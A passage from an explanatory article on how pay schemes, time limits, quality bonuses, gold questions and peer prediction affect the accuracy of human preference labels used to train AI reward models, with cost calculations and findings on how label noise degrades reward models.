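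Scale AI cut the bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed Remotasks Plus in April, moving everyone back to the standard platform. It told workers that the programme had been an experiment. Many said they never received their last payment. Matt Park, a senior vice president at Scale AI, replied that its records showed no outstanding payments and that the company had invested heavily in training and support.

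We can't tell from Remotasks Plus whether hourly pay produces better labels, because the company didn't randomly assign workers to hourly pay. The researchers' later work suggests that productivity held up, but they attribute this partly to a surplus of workers and the threat of replacement. A buyer whose labellers have other options shouldn't expect the same. The details of the contract are more useful for setting up a day rate. Undercounted hours and penalties for crashes made workers bear the cost of the company's own failures, which a paid day should prevent.

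### How time limits undo hourly pay

Time limits are common in data work. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, names average handling time as one of the industry's most widely used metrics. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America, 69% of workers had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and a third did so every week.

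The survey covered 160 people in many kinds of data work. The union and its partner TechEquity recruited them through social media and worker networks. This may have attracted people with complaints, so the percentages may not apply to all US data workers. The individual accounts are more useful because they show how the limits affect pay.

A worker at the vendor Telus described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. Spending ten minutes on it still earned only five minutes' pay. At $14 an hour, the wage some Telus workers reported, every task that takes five minutes or more pays $1.17. The limit therefore turns hourly pay into per-item pay for hard tasks, and a worker who spends ten minutes on each one earns $7 an hour.

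Some time limits are harsher. A former Outlier worker described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing, so a labeller who is still unsure with a minute left does best to submit a guess. The same worker had to read and grade essay-length answers on a project where tasks were supposed to average five minutes. Raters for Google's chatbot, then called Bard, sometimes had only three minutes for each response, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which cites Bloomberg.

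Pressure can come from the contract between the vendor and its client. A worker at Digitive, a subcontractor on Google projects, recalled a manager warning staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company hadn't yet won the project.

Time limits also make the buyer's records inaccurate. Chris, a television writer who worked for Mercor, described turning off the tracking software when he went over a target time and finishing the task unpaid. The log then shows he met the target, and a manager who reads it may conclude the target could be shorter.

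Some time limit per item is reasonable, because a labeller can get stuck on a broken item. After five minutes, the software could offer the labeller help or the option to pass the item on, but it shouldn't stop their pay.

### Signs of failure in the data

A buyer can detect most failures by looking at when each label was submitted and which option the annotator chose, and by checking a sample of the labels. A suspicious pattern in any of these can also have an innocent explanation.

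| Failure | Sign in the data | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing | Many choices made faster than anyone could read the answers | One answer was obviously bad, or the labeller read with the timer off |
| Skipping hard items | More skips than colleagues, mostly on long or technical items | The labeller lacks the expertise |
| Choosing the first answer | One side chosen far more than half the time, although the order is random | Chance, if there are few comparisons |
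| Choosing the longer answer | Longer answers chosen more often than colleagues choose them | The longer answers were better |
| Idling | Long gaps between submissions, with low output for the day | Checking facts, a crash or a shortage of items |
| Padding hours | Logged time well above the time spent on items, or a project that keeps running over | Training, waiting or harder items |
| Late-day decline | Less time per item and lower accuracy in the last two hours | Harder items at the end of the list |
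| Using an AI model | Choices match a chatbot's more often than colleagues' choices do | The labeller and the chatbot are both right |

A habit of choosing the left-hand answer is the easiest to detect, as long as the software shuffles the order. Over 260 comparisons, a careful labeller's share of left-hand choices would rarely fall outside 44% to 56% by chance. A labeller who chooses the left-hand answer 65% of the time is almost certainly favouring that side.

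The buyer should compare how often each labeller chooses the longer answer with how often colleagues working from similar random lists do. If the colleagues choose it in 62% of pairs, as AlpacaFarm's workers did, and one labeller does so in 85%, the buyer should look at that labeller's choices on items where the longer answer is clearly wrong.

A late-day decline in accuracy is hard to see in one labeller's results. Suppose accuracy is 80% for most of the day and 70% in the last two hours. With 20 checks a day, about five fall in those two hours. After ten days, one labeller's estimated drop has a standard error of about seven points, so a real fall of ten points could easily be mistaken for chance. For a team of ten, the standard error is about two points and the decline is clear. The buyer can then shorten the day for everyone or move feedback and training to the afternoon.

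Tracking software can help find idle time and padded hours. Insightful, which sells the software Mercor uses, advertises alerts for unusually low activity and caps on the hours a contractor can log. Careful reading can look like idleness, so managers who get an alert should check the labels before cutting pay. They don't need tracking software to find a 40-minute gap between submissions, because the submission times will show it.

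### Labellers who ask a chatbot

Some labellers now let an AI model choose for them. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate the outputs of AI models. She gave this as one reason for requiring time-tracking software.

It isn't clear how many labellers use language models to do their tasks. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers who work with language data, and 44% said they had observed people using language models in their crowdsourced tasks. Nearly all of those researchers had expected it, but half were unsure what precautions to take. The 44% includes researchers who noticed any AI use, so the share of affected answers could be much lower, though researchers may also have missed some. The survey covered written answers,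 where a model leaves more traces than it does in a choice between A and B.

The researchers most often spotted AI use from a distinctive writing style or unusually fast completion. A preference label has no writing style, and a day rate makes speed a less useful sign of AI use. A labeller paid per item who copies a chatbot's choice earns more by submitting it at once and starting the next item. On a day rate, the same labeller can paste the answers into the chatbot, copy its choice and wait a minute before submitting, and the log will look normal.

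Annotators on a day rate don't earn more by using a chatbot, although doing so still saves them effort. Tight time targets can make chatbots tempting again. One of Mercor's contractors, a retail expert, had to write requests that AI models would fail. When her target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, she switched off the tracker and asked chatbots for help. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-generated.

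Copied choices are especially harmful when the buyer wants to use the labels to test an automated judge. Suppose the judge agrees with human choices 70% of the time, but labellers have copied 20% of the labels from that judge. The measured agreement rises to 76% (0.8 × 70% + 20%), which overstates how often the judge agrees with people. When copied labels are used as training data, the reward model learns to favour the chatbot's choices as well as people's.

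A buyer can look for copying by including comparisons on which careful people and popular chatbots usually disagree. If most labellers side with the chatbot on about 10 of 40 such items and one labeller does so on 30, the buyer has good reason to ask how that person works. The test will miss someone who uses a different model, and the buyer has to replace the items as chatbots change. Asking for a written reason is of limited help because the same chatbot can write it. A spoken explanation of a few recent choices, given during the paid feedback time, is harder to fake.

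## Adding a bonus for checked quality

A day rate lets labellers read carefully without losing money, but they earn the same if they don't. Herbst's typists made more errors when paid a fixed sum than when paid a piece rate for correct work only. A buyer can give labellers on a day rate some reason to take care by paying a bonus to those who do well on checked items. In other online work, such bonuses have improved quality on some tasks and had no effect on others. No published experiment seems to have compared preference labellers with and without such a bonus.

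Choosing what to check is the hard part, because most comparisons have no certain answer. A buyer can use gold questions, hidden repeats or agreement with other labellers, but a badly designed check rewards something other than care.

### How large the bonus must be

Suppose a buyer mixes 50 gold questions into a labeller's week and pays a bonus for at least 42 correct answers. At 260 comparisons a day, one item in 26 is a gold question. A careful labeller who gets 90% of gold questions right passes about 94% of the time. One who coasts at 75% passes about 9% of the time. If a week of care costs the labeller the equivalent of $10 in effort, care pays when

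bonus × (0.942 − 0.092) > $10

The bonus must therefore exceed about $11.80, which is 1.5% of a week's pay at $160 a day.

With fewer gold questions, luck has more influence on who passes, so the bonus must be larger. With ten questions and a pass mark of nine, the careful labeller passes 74% of the time and the coasting labeller 24%, so the bonus must exceed about $20. With a single question, it must exceed about $67, and the careful labeller would still miss the bonus one week in ten.

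This calculation assumes that the labeller either takes full care or coasts, but most people can also choose a level of care in between. Suppose each extra point of accuracy takes more effort than the last, and going from 75% to 90% still takes $10 worth of effort in total. The table shows what a $15 bonus is then worth on average.

| Accuracy on gold questions | Chance of passing | Cost of care | Average gain after effort |
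|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9% | $0 | $1.40 |
| 80% | 31% | $1.10 | $3.50 |
| 85% | 67% | $4.40 | $5.60 |
| 90% | 94% | $10.00 | $4.10 |

The labeller does best at about 86% accuracy, just above the pass mark of 84%. The buyer would need to offer a bonus of about $44 to keep the labeller at 90%. A pass mark of 45 out of 50 would allow a much smaller bonus, but a labeller who is 90% accurate would miss it 38% of the time.

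### Effort the company can't see

*How Humans Help LLMs* and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), two papers by overlapping teams, analyse this problem for preference labels. Both treat it as a game in which the company offers a contract and the labeller then decides how much care to take.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the hidden choice is η (eta), the share of items that the labeller judges carefully. On the rest, the labeller flips a coin. The two sides want different things:

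company's gain = value of labels at quality η − pay

labeller's gain = satisfaction from pay − effort needed for quality η

As quality rises, further improvements are worth less to the company and take more effort from the labeller. The company would like to pay for η directly, but it sees only how the labeller does on the checked items. It also has to offer enough for the labeller to accept the job.

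Both papers assume that labellers are risk-averse. A risk-averse person would rather have $50 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. A bonus that depends partly on luck is therefore worth less to the labeller than its average value, and the company has to make up the difference. If labellers cared only about their average pay, checking one item would be enough in theory, because the company could offer the $67 bonus from the example above and cut base pay to match.

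The papers compare two simple contracts. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to anyone who reaches the pass mark. A linear contract pays in proportion to the score, for example a set sum for each correct gold answer. The researchers measure each contract by the company's loss compared with an ideal world in which it could observe effort directly. As the number of checks, n, grows, the loss shrinks in proportion to

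binary contract: 1/√(n log n)

linear contract: 1/n

*How Humans Help LLMs* also proves that no contract can beat the 1/n rate. Starting from 50 checks, a company would need about 500 to cut its loss to a tenth with a linear contract, and about 2,500 with a binary one. These rates apply when n is large, so they don't show which contract gives the smaller loss at 50 checks.

The binary contract does worse because labellers adjust their effort to it. When the company adds checks, luck matters less, so a labeller can aim closer to the pass mark and still expect to pass. Frick, Iijima and Ishii had earlier found that binary contracts were best, but in their analysis workers could choose among only a few fixed levels of effort, so they couldn't aim just above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues extend the binary result to other kinds of score, such as quality ratings for answers that labellers write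 themselves.

In the example, a $44 bonus with a pass mark of 42 keeps the labeller at 90% accuracy, but weekly pay varies with a standard deviation of about $10. Paying $2.67 for each correct gold answer gives the same incentive with a standard deviation of under $6. However, it adds about $120 to average weekly pay, so the buyer would have to lower the day rate to compensate.

Liu and colleagues say one advantage of the binary contract is that it gives the company clearer control over how much care labellers take. A pass mark is also easier to explain. A buyer with few checks and a new team could reasonably start with a pass mark and move to payment per correct answer later.

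### Checking with an expert or with repeats

Both contracts depend on how well each check distinguishes careful work from guessing, and an expert's check does this poorly on close calls. If 60% of careful people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a careful labeller agrees with a careful expert only 52% of the time, while someone flipping a coin agrees 50% of the time. If careful people split 90 to 10, the agreement rates are 82% for the careful labeller and 50% for the coin flipper.

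*How Humans Help LLMs* applies this reasoning to four existing preference datasets, using reward models to estimate how people would split where the data didn't include an estimate. On three, a company would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per person to tell fully careful labellers from less careful ones with reasonable confidence. On the fourth, Skywork, most comparisons had a clear winner and far fewer checks were enough. If a company can afford to have experts check several hundred labels per person each week, it might as well hire those experts to do the labelling.

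The researchers therefore propose basing the bonus on self-consistency, since a labeller can have stable preferences even where the population is split. In the model, a labeller's two choices on a repeated item match with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ (delta) measures how unstable a careful labeller's choices are. In the main calculations, the repeats gave the company better results than expert checks, most clearly on PKU, a dataset full of close calls. The linear contract also improved faster than the binary one as checks increased. These are calculations with assumed preferences and costs of effort, not a trial of pay on real labellers.

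The main calculations set δ at 0.02, so a fully careful labeller contradicts themselves on only 1% of repeats. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did not pick the same side on 32% of repeats after three days. If they were all being careful, δ would be 0.64. For a labeller who is careful on 90% of items, each repeat would then provide about a thirtieth as much information, by the paper's measure. The researchers tried other values of δ and report the same general pattern, but a buyer should measure δ before relying on repeats. Showing the repeat after an hour instead of three days would raise the match rate, partly because labellers would remember their first choice.

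The model also assumes that careless labellers choose at random. In practice, a bonus for self-consistency alone would encourage them to pick the longer answer every time.

One project has paid such a bonus, although for marking images. In *CRACKS*, Prabhushankar, Kokilepersaud and colleagues (2024) asked 26 novices and eight graduate students to trace geological faults in 400 images of rock beneath the North Sea. Each batch held 20 different images, two of which appeared three times without the annotators being told. Annotators earned an extra $1 for each batch in which their repeated tracings were similar enough, up to $20 on top of $71.20 for the whole job. A geophysicist who traced the same images was more consistent than the novices and students. Everyone could earn the bonus, so we can't tell whether it made anyone more careful. Preference labels are also easier to give by habit than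 fault tracings, since an annotator can click the longer response in a second.

### Choosing gold questions

Gold questions catch habits that repeats miss, as long as the buyer picks them well. Liu and colleagues derive two criteria from their model:

- **High certainty.** Careful people should nearly all choose the same answer. If they would split evenly, a wrong answer doesn't show carelessness, and the buyer ends up withholding bonuses over taste.
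- **The same format as ordinary items.** If labellers can spot the gold questions, they can take care on those and rush the rest.

To find suitable gold questions cheaply, the researchers use a reward model and keep the comparisons whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to 0 or 1. They tested this on six preference datasets, looking at the 10% of comparisons the model was most certain about. In most of the datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded one for more than 90% of these comparisons. They suggest having experts review the shortlist and using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions. A small set is risky because labellers can share the answers.

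They then compared these gold questions with a standard attention check from survey research. They recruited 90 people on Prolific to choose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were checks. For 45 people, the checks were ordinary-looking gold questions. The other 45 got attention checks, which were the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular response for the bonus. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both checks right. The other seven comparisons had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy on them.

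| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated careful from careless people better, but the experiment is too small to rule out chance. If a quarter of each group failed, the four-point difference between the gaps would have a standard error of nearly seven points. The researchers also suggest that gold questions influence behaviour more strongly, but the experiment doesn't test that because nobody worked without a bonus.

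The attention checks had another flaw. The researchers chose at random which response the added line named, so someone who took the main instructions seriously could fail. In one example, the task was to choose the safer answer, but to pass the check, people had to select a response explaining how to hurt an ex-partner on social media.

Gold questions can be too easy when the correct choice is highly certain. If one answer is rude or obviously dangerous, a labeller can choose correctly from the first sentence. In the best gold questions, the correct choice is certain, but only after reading both answers in full. For example, one of two similar explanations might give a wrong date near the end. A buyer can make these questions by planting one clear error in a copy of a good answer.

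Items chosen by a reward model can also reflect its biases. If the model scores long answers higher, the longer answer will be correct in most of the gold questions, and a labeller who always picks it will earn the bonus. The buyer should make sure the longer answer is wrong in about half of them. A labeller who copies a chatbot's choices would also earn the bonus on most items that are easy for a reward model, so the bonus needs to be combined with the checks for copying described in the previous section.

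### Paying for agreement with other labellers

A buyer without enough gold questions could pay labellers for matching one another, but labellers may then start to guess what most people will say. Suppose careful labellers prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs. Two careful labellers both choose the longer answer in 54% of pairs, both choose the shorter one in 14%, and disagree in 32%. A careful labeller therefore matches a colleague 68% of the time, while one who always picks the longer answer matches 70% of the time without reading anything.

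Labellers who honestly report a minority judgement can expect to earn less under this scheme. A labeller who prefers the shorter answer can expect a colleague to agree only 47% of the time, so choosing the longer one improves the odds of a match. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that paying for simple agreement rewards honesty only if, whichever view a labeller holds, a colleague is most likely to share it.

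Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, is meant to fix this by rewarding matches that reveal something about the item. Zhang and colleagues compare several later versions, including peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on a rarer answer. A match on "longer" earns 1/0.70, or 1.43 points, and a match on "shorter" earns 1/0.30, or 3.33. The labeller who prefers the shorter answer now expects 1.56 points for saying so and 0.76 for switching to "longer".

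Another version, correlated agreement, deducts a point if the labeller's choice on one item matches a colleague's choice on a different item. Someone who always clicks on the longer answer matches colleagues as often on different items as on the same one, so their score averages zero.

Zhang and colleagues add a method called enforced agreement, which fixes in advance how many times each answer should appear. With a half-and-half rule, if a labeller chose "longer" on 70 of 100 items, the method would switch 20 of those choices, picked at random, to "shorter" before scoring. Labellers then gain nothing by overusing the popular answer. The buyer should keep the original choices for the dataset.

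| Method | Honest labeller | Labeller who always picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Peer truth serum | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Enforced agreement, half and half | 0.57 | 0.50 |

These are average scores in the invented example when everyone else is honest. The scales differ, so only the comparison within each row matters. Every method except simple agreement favours the honest labeller.

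If a buyer scores only a few items and pays a bonus only for very high scores, gambling can be worthwhile for labellers. Under peer truth serum, a labeller who always picks the shorter answer earns the top score of 3.33 on 30% of items, compared with 14% for an honest labeller, but has a lower average score. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the existing methods they examined rules out such gambles without strong assumptions.

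One remedy is a lottery for a fixed prize, in which a higher score gives a better chance of winning. Anyone who prefers more money to less then wants the highest average score. But the lottery adds luck, which makes it harder for labellers to see that careful work earns more. The researchers reduce the effect of luck by splitting the items into groups and holding a separate draw for each. For choices between two options, enforced agreement needs no lottery, and in most of their tests it responded to effort more reliably than the other methods that rule out gambling.

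None of these methods would stop labellers from copying the same chatbot. Suppose everyone in the example did so, and the chatbot chose the longer answer 70% of the time. They would match on every item, and their average score under correlated agreement would be 0.42, more than four times the honest score. Any shared shortcut whose choice varies from item to item, such as picking the answer with more bullet points, has the same effect.

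Peer prediction also protects only some minority views. It rewards a labeller who notices a merit in the shorter answer if colleagues tend to notice it too. Under correlated agreement, a labeller whose tastes are unrelated to those of other labellers scores zero on average, as does someone who doesn't read the answers. The method is therefore a poor fit for datasets such as Meta's Community Alignment, which was built to record differences in values.

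A further assumption is that participants start with the same beliefs about how likely each answer is. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to train and evaluate language models, calls this unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. It also proves that the assumption is unnecessary when the pool of participants is large and varied enough. That may help a platform with thousands of labellers, but a buyer with a team of ten should probably put the effort into gold questions.

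### What bonuses did in experiments

In the most informative test, Ho and colleagues asked 1,000 MTurk workers to find spelling mistakes in an article containing 20 planted typos. Everyone earned a base of 50 cents, and some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. These workers found 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus, but so did workers who received the extra $1 regardless of how many they found. The conditional bonus therefore improved quality no more than a raise did, though it cost less because not everyone earned it.

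In another part of the experiment, Ho and colleagues told some workers that finding a single typo would guarantee their base pay. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer typos than workers without the guarantee, probably because they no longer feared having their work rejected. Among workers who could earn the quality bonus, the guarantee made no significant difference. A day rate also guarantees pay, so a bonus may restore some of the care that per-item workers take for fear of losing their pay.

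The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact pass mark. Ho and colleagues found that small bonuses had little or no effect, which may explain some earlier null results. Shaw and colleagues compared 14 incentive schemes and saw little difference in quality, but their bonuses were only 3 cents on top of base pay of 30 cents. Of their four performance-based schemes, only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers made a statistically significant difference. In a laboratory study by Gneezy and Rustichini, students did worse on IQ questions with a very small bonus than with none. Yin, Chen and Sun found that bonus size made no difference, but even their smallest bonus was four times the base pay and they had no group without a bonus, so their result doesn't show that bonuses fail.

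The $11.80 bonus in the example may therefore be too small in practice. In theory it makes careful work worthwhile, but a labeller earning $800 a week may not notice an extra 1.5%. The bonus that worked in the proofreading experiment was twice the base pay. There is no good evidence on how large a bonus between these two sizes must be to improve the work of someone on a day rate.

Ho and colleagues also found tasks on which a bonus didn't help. On those tasks, workers who spent longer did no better. A buyer can check for this in pilot data by comparing time spent with accuracy on gold questions. If slower labellers aren't more accurate, better instructions or different labellers are more likely to help than a bonus.

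### Bonuses on top of a daily salary

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu, combined a daily salary with a bonus for quality. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, they paid people to complete office tasks to compare human workers with AI agents. Among those whose work passed an expert's check, the top quarter each day earned 1.5 times the base salary and the next quarter earned 1.25 times. On a $160 day rate, these bonuses would be $80 and $40.

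The ranking also rewarded speed. Work that needed revision scored zero. If two people both passed at the first attempt and one took over 30% longer, the faster person scored 2 and the slower person 1. That suited the project, which was meant to measure how quickly people could do the tasks properly. The expert could inspect a finished spreadsheet or document before anyone earned points for speed. An expert has much less to inspect in a preference label, so the same rule would mostly encourage skimming.

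Daily rankings would be unreliable even without the reward for speed, because with only 20 gold questions a day, luck would often decide who reached the top quarter. A ranking also makes one labeller's bonus depend on colleagues' scores, so labellers have less reason to help each other with unclear rules. A fixed pass mark over a longer period avoids both problems.

### Disputes over fairness

A bonus works only if labellers expect to receive it when they earn it. In the survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, 73.0% of about 150 workers said a bonus would make them try harder, and 49.3% said higher pay would. The survey did not measure their actual effort. Some workers added that a bonus motivates them only when the buyer has a good reputation. One complained that buyers can take as long as they like to pay bonuses, "assuming they even do".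 A company can also lose workers' trust if its bonuses are only weakly related to performance, as the Remotasks Plus bonuses were.

The workers were also frustrated when buyers rejected work without explanation, and many thought common quality checks were unfair or useless. For example, some buyers set a minimum time per task, and workers reported that they did something else until it had passed. A labeller on a day rate could do the same if given a minimum reading time.

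Even a well-designed bonus will sometimes go to the wrong people. In a team of 20 labellers who are all 90% accurate, about one will miss the 42-out-of-50 pass mark each week by chance. This mistake is tolerable if the labeller loses only a modest bonus and keeps the full day rate, but the buyer shouldn't use the same weekly test to decide whom to dismiss.

Labellers should know the pass mark and the payment date in advance, and anyone who misses the bonus should be able to see some of the gold questions they got wrong. The buyer then has to retire those questions, because labellers may share them. If several careful labellers give the same "wrong" answer, the buyer should remove the question and recalculate everyone's bonus, since the correct answer probably wasn't certain enough for a gold question.

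## Working out the cost and running a trial

On a day rate, labellers who take longer over each comparison produce fewer labels for the same money. The extra care is worth paying for only if accuracy rises enough to make up for the lost labels. At the prices in the planet experiment, the more expensive labels would have to be about 73.6% accurate to give the same value for money as cheaper labels that are 70% accurate, assuming mistakes are random. A buyer needs a trial to find out whether a day rate would raise accuracy that much. The trial needs about 86 labellers on each kind of pay to reliably detect a rise from 70% to 75%.

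### Fewer careful labels or more hasty ones

Suppose careful people would choose the more detailed answer in 60% of comparisons, a lead of 20 points over the less detailed one. Labellers who make random mistakes and are right 70% of the time will choose it in only 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), a lead of 8 points. If a is accuracy, then

recorded lead = true lead × (2a − 1)

At 70% accuracy, 2a − 1 is 0.4. To recover the true lead, the buyer has to divide the recorded one by 0.4, which also makes the sampling error 2.5 times as large. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the buyer needs 2.5², or 6.25, times as many labels to get back to the precision of perfect ones. The information in each label is therefore roughly proportional to

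(2a − 1)²

A perfect label scores 1, a coin flip scores 0 and a label with 70% accuracy scores 0.16. The approximation works best when the true lead is small.

Two pay schemes give the same information per dollar when (2a − 1)² divided by the cost of a label is equal for both. If the cheap labels have accuracy a₁ and cost c₁, and the dearer ones cost c₂, the dearer ones break even at

a₂ = ½ + (a₁ − ½) × √(c₂ / c₁)

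Mao and colleagues paid $0.0331 for each graph under per-item pay and an average of $0.0462 under per-minute pay. The accuracies in the table below are illustrative and don't come from the experiment.

| | Per-item pay | Per-minute pay | Per-minute pay | Per-minute pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 72% | 73.6% | 75% |
| Labels for $1,000 | 30,200 | 21,600 | 21,600 | 21,600 |
| Equivalent number of perfect labels | 4,830 | 4,190 | 4,830 | 5,410 |

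At 75%, the buyer gets 12% more information for the same money. At 72%, it gets 13% less, even though the labels are better.

The accuracy that more expensive labels need to break even depends on the accuracy of the cheap ones. They need to be 61.8% accurate if the cheap labels are 60% accurate, and 85.4% accurate if the cheap labels are 80% accurate. Paying for more careful labelling is therefore easiest to justify where labellers are currently less accurate.

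The break-even point also depends on wages. The planet workers on per-item pay earned 16% more per hour than those paid by the minute, which reduced the savings from paying per item. At equal hourly wages, labels paid for by the minute would have cost 62% more and would have had to reach 75.5% to break even. If the buyer also spends five cents per comparison on generating the answers and checking the work, the difference in labellers' pay matters less and the break-even point falls to 71.5%.

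The same square appears in research on crowdsourcing. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) measures the quality of a crowd by the average of (2a − 1)² across its workers, and proves that the number of answers a buyer needs per question scales inversely with that average.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reach a similar result for a method that trains a language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. Their limit on the trained model's shortfall is proportional to

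1/(2a − 1) × √(d/n)

where n is the number of labels and d is the number of adjustable values in the model. To keep the limit the same when accuracy falls, n has to grow with 1/(2a − 1)². This is a worst-case limit, and it assumes random mistakes and a training method that corrects for them.

### Mistakes that more labels can't fix

Random mistakes partly cancel out. If 25 labellers are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 98% of the time. But if they all skim and pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 70% of comparisons, the majority vote is only as accurate as each labeller, at 70%. Adding more labellers with the same habit wouldn't help, because they would all be wrong about the same items.

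The break-even formula therefore can't be used to compare a scheme that produces random mistakes with one that produces a shared habit. If per-item pay encourages labellers to choose by length, the buyer can't correct this by spending the savings on more per-item labels.

Mistakes also tend to cluster on hard items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement in preference data. Suppose hasty labellers are 90% accurate on the easy half of the comparisons and 50% on the hard half. They average 70%, but their labels on the hard half are no better than chance and contain no information. If slower labellers match them on the easy half and reach 60% on the hard half, their average is only 75%, but a reward model can learn about hard items only from their labels.

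Slower work may improve accuracy more on easy items than on hard ones, as it did in the planet experiment, so a buyer should calculate accuracy separately for each group before using the formula.

### Combining and filtering labels

A buyer can collect several quick labels for each comparison and take the majority, instead of paying for slower work. In OpenAI's 2020 summary project, Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority of three labels agreed with researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for single labels. If the researchers had always been right and the labellers had made independent mistakes, the majority would have agreed with the researchers 81% of the time. The labellers probably shared some mistakes, and the researchers' own choices were also inconsistent.

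If we treat agreement with researchers as accuracy, one label at 72% has an information score of 0.19. A majority vote of three labels on the same comparison scores 0.29 but costs three times as much. Spending that money on single labels for three different comparisons gives a total of 0.58, twice as much information. The researchers usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. Majority votes make more sense for a test set, where each answer has to be right.

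Filtering out weak labels generally made OpenAI's reward models less accurate. Labels that labellers marked as low-confidence were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the labellers who agreed least with their colleagues didn't help either. This is probably because, according to the formula, even a label with 60% accuracy contains a little information, and the buyer has already paid for it.

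A buyer can do better than a simple majority vote by giving more weight to reliable labellers. Suppose every labeller on one team is 75% accurate, while on another team half are always right and half are guessing. Both teams average 75%, but by Karger and colleagues' measure the mixed team is worth twice as much (0.50 against 0.25), provided the buyer can work out who is guessing. Karger and colleagues do this by comparing labellers' answers to the same questions, and they assume that each labeller appears once and never returns, as on MTurk. A day-rate team stays together, so the buyer has much longer to learn which labellers are reliable.

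Filtering is more useful against a shared habit if the buyer can find the labels the habit affected. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimated how much each label in a set from Anthropic raised or lowered a reward model's error on a small trusted set. In the trusted set's comparisons, the better answer was also short, so labels that rewarded length alone stood out. People who rechecked the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 of them wrong, compared with 13 of 100 labels chosen at random.

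They also judged that 38 of the flagged labels were correct and 15 were ties, so a buyer should recheck flagged labels rather than delete them automatically. In a test with deliberately biased labels, reversing a small number of flagged ones improved the reward model's accuracy on the trusted set. Some improvement was expected, because the researchers had used that set to find the labels. The method could detect biased labels with only 50 trusted examples, which most buyers could afford.

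### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Random mistakes in the labels do surprisingly little harm to a reward model's accuracy, the usual test, which measures how often the model picks the answer that people preferred. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy on a standard benchmark with the original labels, 80.4% after a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones, and 75.7% after half were replaced. A random label is right about half the time, so replacing half the labels added wrong ones to only about a quarter of the data.

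However, the usual test can miss serious damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's data after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but it changed which answer the model scored higher in 11% of the test pairs. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model, and about 33% for a larger one. The changes in ranking are more worrying, because a smaller gap does no harm if the ranking stays the same.

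The correlation between scores and length also rose as the labels got worse, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Random mistakes can therefore increase the effect of a bias in the data, because they weaken the evidence for everything else.

Mistakes on close calls did the most damage. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two answers scored closest, the small model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the widest score gaps. But reversing every close call creates a consistent error, which is worse than a hurried labeller's guesses, since half of those would be right.

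Wu also tested how well the reward models choose between new answers, since developers use them for this. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu took the answer each reward model scored highest in groups of different sizes. As the share of reversed labels rose, the chosen answers improved less, until at 50% they were no better than random picks. Yet every reward model's scores for its chosen answers rose as the groups grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. The judge was a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test measures agreement with that model and not with people.

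In 2023, Dubois and colleagues found a related problem with AlpacaFarm's simulated labellers. The researchers reversed 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels, then used the reward model to choose answers from larger and larger groups. With 25% or more reversed, the chosen answers got better at first and then worse, because more of them were answers the reward model had scored too highly. A developer with noisy labels therefore has to stop optimising sooner.

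Dubois and colleagues also found some evidence that matching people's tastes matters more than consistency. One human label disagreed with the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4 labels. Yet people preferred the model trained on human labels to a fixed baseline model in 55% of comparisons, and the one trained on GPT-4 labels in 50%. Workers from the same small pool supplied the labels and judged the results, so their shared tastes may explain part of the difference.

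Once a buyer has many labels, a few more or a few less may hardly matter. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a large model standing in for human labellers. The improvement in the chosen answers, measured at the best stopping point, grew roughly with

√(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, although the researchers suspect that more data is then needed for the mistakes to average out.

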